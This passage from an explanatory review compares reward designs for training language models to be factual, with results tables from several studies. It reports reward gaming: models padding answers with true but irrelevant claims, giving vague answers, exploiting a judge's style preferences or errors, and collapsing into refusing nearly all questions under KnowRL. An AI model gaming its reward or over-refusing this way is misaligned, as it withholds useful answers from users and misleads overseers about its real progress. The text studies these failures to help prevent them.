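The binary reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues applies the same rule to whole answers. They took questions from real users and collected up to ten web pages for each one before training. During training, a program selects the eight passages most relevant to an answer, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checks the answer for contradictions with them. The answer gets 1 if the model finds no contradictions and 0 otherwise. The judge reads the whole answer at once instead of splitting it into claims, which made training two to four times faster than with a VeriScore reward.

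The judge's instructions give full marks to information missing from the passages, provided nothing contradicts it. An unverifiable claim therefore does not lower the score here either, which protects true claims about obscure subjects when the search is poor, but also protects invented anecdotes.

The table compares rewards for training Qwen3-8B. The second column gives the share of claims in long answers that the test's evidence didn't support. The study counts all of these claims as false. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model, with a correction for length.

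| Training | False claims, long answers | Wrong answers, short questions | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Preference training on factual answers (DPO) | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Judge's rating of general quality, 0 to 10 | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Share of supported claims (VeriScore) | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The two factuality rewards removed similar amounts of false material from long answers, but the continuous one made the answers much less useful. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the model trained on it gave vaguer answers, with more high-level statements that are trivially true. With the binary reward, the average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely fell, from 8.8 to 8.6. The study's measure treats unsupported claims as false, although the reward doesn't, so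 the steady number of correct claims also suggests that the model didn't fill its answers with made-up claims that the reward wouldn't count as false.

On short questions, the model learned to refuse. It declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, which asks about both famous and obscure subjects, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the prompt required a guess, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so training hadn't made it less able to answer.

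These results need an explanation, because refusing everything or writing long answers with no checkable claims would have earned the highest possible reward. If each of n claims has an independent chance e of contradicting the passages, the expected reward is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls with each added claim. With e = 0.05, an answer with thirty claims passes 21% of the time and one with five claims passes 77%.

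The KL penalty supplies part of the explanation. If π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model writes answer y, the best trade-off between the reward and the penalty gives y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β).

Under the binary reward, the formula multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor. A detailed answer and a vague one that both pass therefore keep their original proportions, as do right answers and refusals. Under a continuous reward, a vague answer with 90% of its claims supported gets a larger factor than a detailed one with 80%, so training shifts probability from the detailed answer to the vague one even if both are good. GRPO only approximates this optimum, and training usually stops short of it, but the formula explains why a starting model that already gives detailed answers can keep giving them.

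The protection depends on β. With β at 0.001, the model exploited the binary reward by giving very short answers, and its AlpacaEval score fell. At 0.003, its answers stayed informative. But the paper also gives 0.001 as the setting for its successful run with Qwen3-8B. Both statements could be correct if the test of β used the smaller Qwen3-4B, for which the main setting was 0.003. Either way, a developer would have to tune β for each model.

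The comparison with the continuous reward has other weaknesses. Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped that run after 1,000 steps because the model's general abilities were getting worse, while the others typically ran for 2,000. With Qwen3-4B, the continuous reward lowered the AlpacaEval score by only 3.3 points, compared with 12.5 for the larger model. The continuous reward also seems to have measured only precision, without the relevance term its inventors had added. Luo and colleagues include that term in their version of the same baseline, and it matters a great deal.

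### Which part of the binary reward helps

The binary and continuous rewards differ in their number of possible values, in whether they grade whole answers or individual claims, and in how they treat unverifiable claims. Chen, Asai and colleagues therefore tested three rewards in between.

| Reward | Possible values | What the judge grades | Cost of an unverifiable claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
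| Binary reward | 0 or 1 | Whole answer | None | Quality preserved |
| Rating by the same judge | 0 to 10 | Whole answer | None | Model exploited the judge's taste in style |
| VeriScore cut at 0.5 | 0 or 1 | Separate claims | Same as a refuted claim | Quality fell |
| Share of claims not contradicted | Continuous | Separate claims | None | Model added true but less relevant statements |

The rating is the most informative variant because it kept the same judge, passages and definition of an error. The prompt defined the rating as the judge's confidence that the answer contained no factual error, so this variant in effect compared a verdict with a confidence score, and the verdict did better. This may be partly because GRPO magnifies small differences. A judge that finds no error in any of eight answers can still give some of them a 9 and others an 8, and training then rewards whatever distinguishes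 them.

Limiting the reward to two values isn't enough, though, because VeriScore with a cut-off still made the answers worse. That reward was far more lenient than the binary one. An answer with five supported claims out of ten could get full marks, while a single contradicted claim would have reduced its binary reward to 0. The experiment can't show whether the damage came from the lenient cut-off, from splitting the answer into claims or from penalising unverifiable claims. A reward that graded claims separately but gave 1 only when none was contradicted would have helped separate these causes.

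The fourth row shows that a model can also game a reward that doesn't penalize unverifiable claims. If the reward is the share of claims that nothing contradicts, adding an obviously true claim raises the reward unless it is already 1. Under the binary reward, adding true claims gains nothing because they can't make up for an error.

With a two-valued reward, the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all contain a contradiction. They all get 0, even if one has a single error and another has twenty. If each answer makes thirty claims and each claim has a 20% chance of contradiction, only about one answer in 800 would contain no contradictions. A continuous reward would still give better answers higher scores, so it could be more useful for a weak model or for very long answers.

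### Paying for detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues kept the continuous reward and added terms to block the ways of gaming it. For an answer with T claims, S of them supported, their reward is

S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μw,

or −1 if the answer breaks the required format. The first term is almost the same as factual precision. The second pays for detail. In the third, w is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the starting model's answer to the same question, and 0 otherwise, so the reward combines a continuous score with a verdict.

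They added the third term after an early model, asked who Leon Wildes is, replied that he is an immigration lawyer and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Such an answer scores high on both precision and detail. The table shows how each term affected Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

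| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

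Anyone who looked only at the first two measures would have chosen the third row, which has the best precision but the worst answers. Adding the relevance term to precision lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate by almost 11 points. This suggests that the continuous reward in the other study did damage partly because it lacked a relevance term.

The relevance term can be too small to deter padding. If an answer has ten claims and seven are supported, the first term of its reward is 7/11, or 0.64. Adding five true but irrelevant claims raises this to 12/16, or 0.75. The gain of 0.11 is larger than the 0.1 the model would lose if the judge stopped preferring its answer. A larger μ would make padding less attractive but would also give the judge's taste more influence.

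### An independent test of five methods

Most of these results come from the researchers who designed the reward. Amatya and colleagues independently tested five methods, including KnowRL and the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, which they call FactGRPO. They could not fully reproduce any of the published results. In a common test using Llama 3.1 8B, with two sets of long answers and two of short answers, no method clearly beat the untrained model.

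Only two gains were statistically significant. FAITH, a method designed for short answers, had higher precision on biographies after irrelevant claims were removed, but its biographies were only about three words long. FactGRPO gained 0.017 in F1 on the same test, far less than its published improvement. On TruthfulQA, FactGRPO's accuracy fell by about 18 percentage points and FAITH's by about 25.

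#### True but irrelevant claims

FactGRPO's reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography. When asked about a garden designer called Diego Suarez, one model generated a disclaimer that it had no information about him, followed by a description of what garden designers do. The answer scored 0.93 on the precision term and 0 on relevance. True but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies.

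The figure was between 36% and 46% for every method that produced long answers, so it doesn't show that the reward caused the problem. The Suarez answer also came from a run in which Amatya and colleagues left out the relevance term. A second run with the term behaved much the same, but both runs lasted 400 steps, about a tenth of the original training. The average reward hardly changed in that time, so the model had little chance to learn to exploit it. The stronger evidence is that such claims still raise the reward when the relevance term is included.

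#### Collapse into refusals

KnowRL shows that a reward based on verdicts can also fail badly. Its correctness reward is 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. If the model has probability p of answering correctly, an attempt has an expected reward of 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, so attempting an answer is better than refusing only when p is above two thirds. The starting model answered only about 2% of its attempted SimpleQA questions correctly, so its best policy under this reward is to refuse almost everything.

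Four of the five training runs ended that way, with refusal rates of 97% to 100% in the last fifth of training. In the fifth run, which combined the preliminary training stage described in the paper with a lower learning rate than in the released code, the model refused only 0.2% of the time. The model could gain the same reward by refusing in all five runs, but the other settings determined whether it learned to do so.

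Amatya and colleagues also tested the released KnowRL model. Excluding refusals, its accuracy on 500 SimpleQA questions rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, close to the published improvement. But refusals rose from 10% to 93% of questions, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

#### The effect of the judge and the evidence

The choice of judge and evidence changed the scores more than any training method did. Using a different judge changed up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web results lowered precision, as described earlier, and moved FactGRPO and another method, FLAME, from below the untrained model to above it. A developer who trained with one source and tested with the other could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about whether the training worked.

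The study may have missed real gains because it used one model with 8 billion parameters, updated only small add-on sets of weights, trained most methods for less time than their developers had, and ran each method once. The five methods it tested didn't include TruthRL or the binary reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues, so the results for those two still lack a comparable independent test.

### Learning to please the judge

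Even with a well-designed reward, training can make a judge's mistakes more common by rewarding them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured this on medical and scientific questions. A judge checked answers against written criteria, and a panel of other judges checked whether the credit it gave was correct. One training run used GPT-4o mini as the judge, which agreed with the panel 76% to 82% of the time, and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed 92% of the time.

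With the weaker judge, the reward rose sharply, while the panel's score for the same answers improved much less and then levelled off. Among the criteria the judge newly credited during training, the share the panel rejected rose by 26 percentage points in medicine and 12 in science. The stronger judge reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. An agreement rate measured before training is therefore a poor guide to how reliable the judge will be by the end.

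Training on a judge's grades can make a model's answers worse, as well as waste training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared judges that reason before grading with judges that don't, and used a separate gold-standard judge to measure the models' real progress. Models trained with the non-reasoning judges kept getting higher rewards from them but began to get lower ones from the gold-standard judge. A developer who watched only the training reward would have missed the decline. The study reports substantially different results for reasoning judges, so how a judge reaches its grade can matter as well as the form of the grade.

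Training on a judge's verdicts can also teach a model to leave out true claims. In Amatya and colleagues' study, two people independently checked 300 claims that VeriScore had graded. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. The people had seen the same kind of search results and counted unsettled claims as unsupported, so the evidence did support the other 35% of the rejected claims. A model trained on these verdicts would lose reward for such claims and could raise its score by dropping them.

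One safeguard is to test the model with a judge that played no part in its training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did this for relevance, using Llama 3.1 8B as the judge during training and GPT-4o afterwards. For factuality, they changed the models that extracted and checked the claims but kept VeriScore's general procedure, including its reliance on Google results. If a false claim is common on the web, both versions of the checker could accept it, and the model's mistake would count as an improvement in the test.
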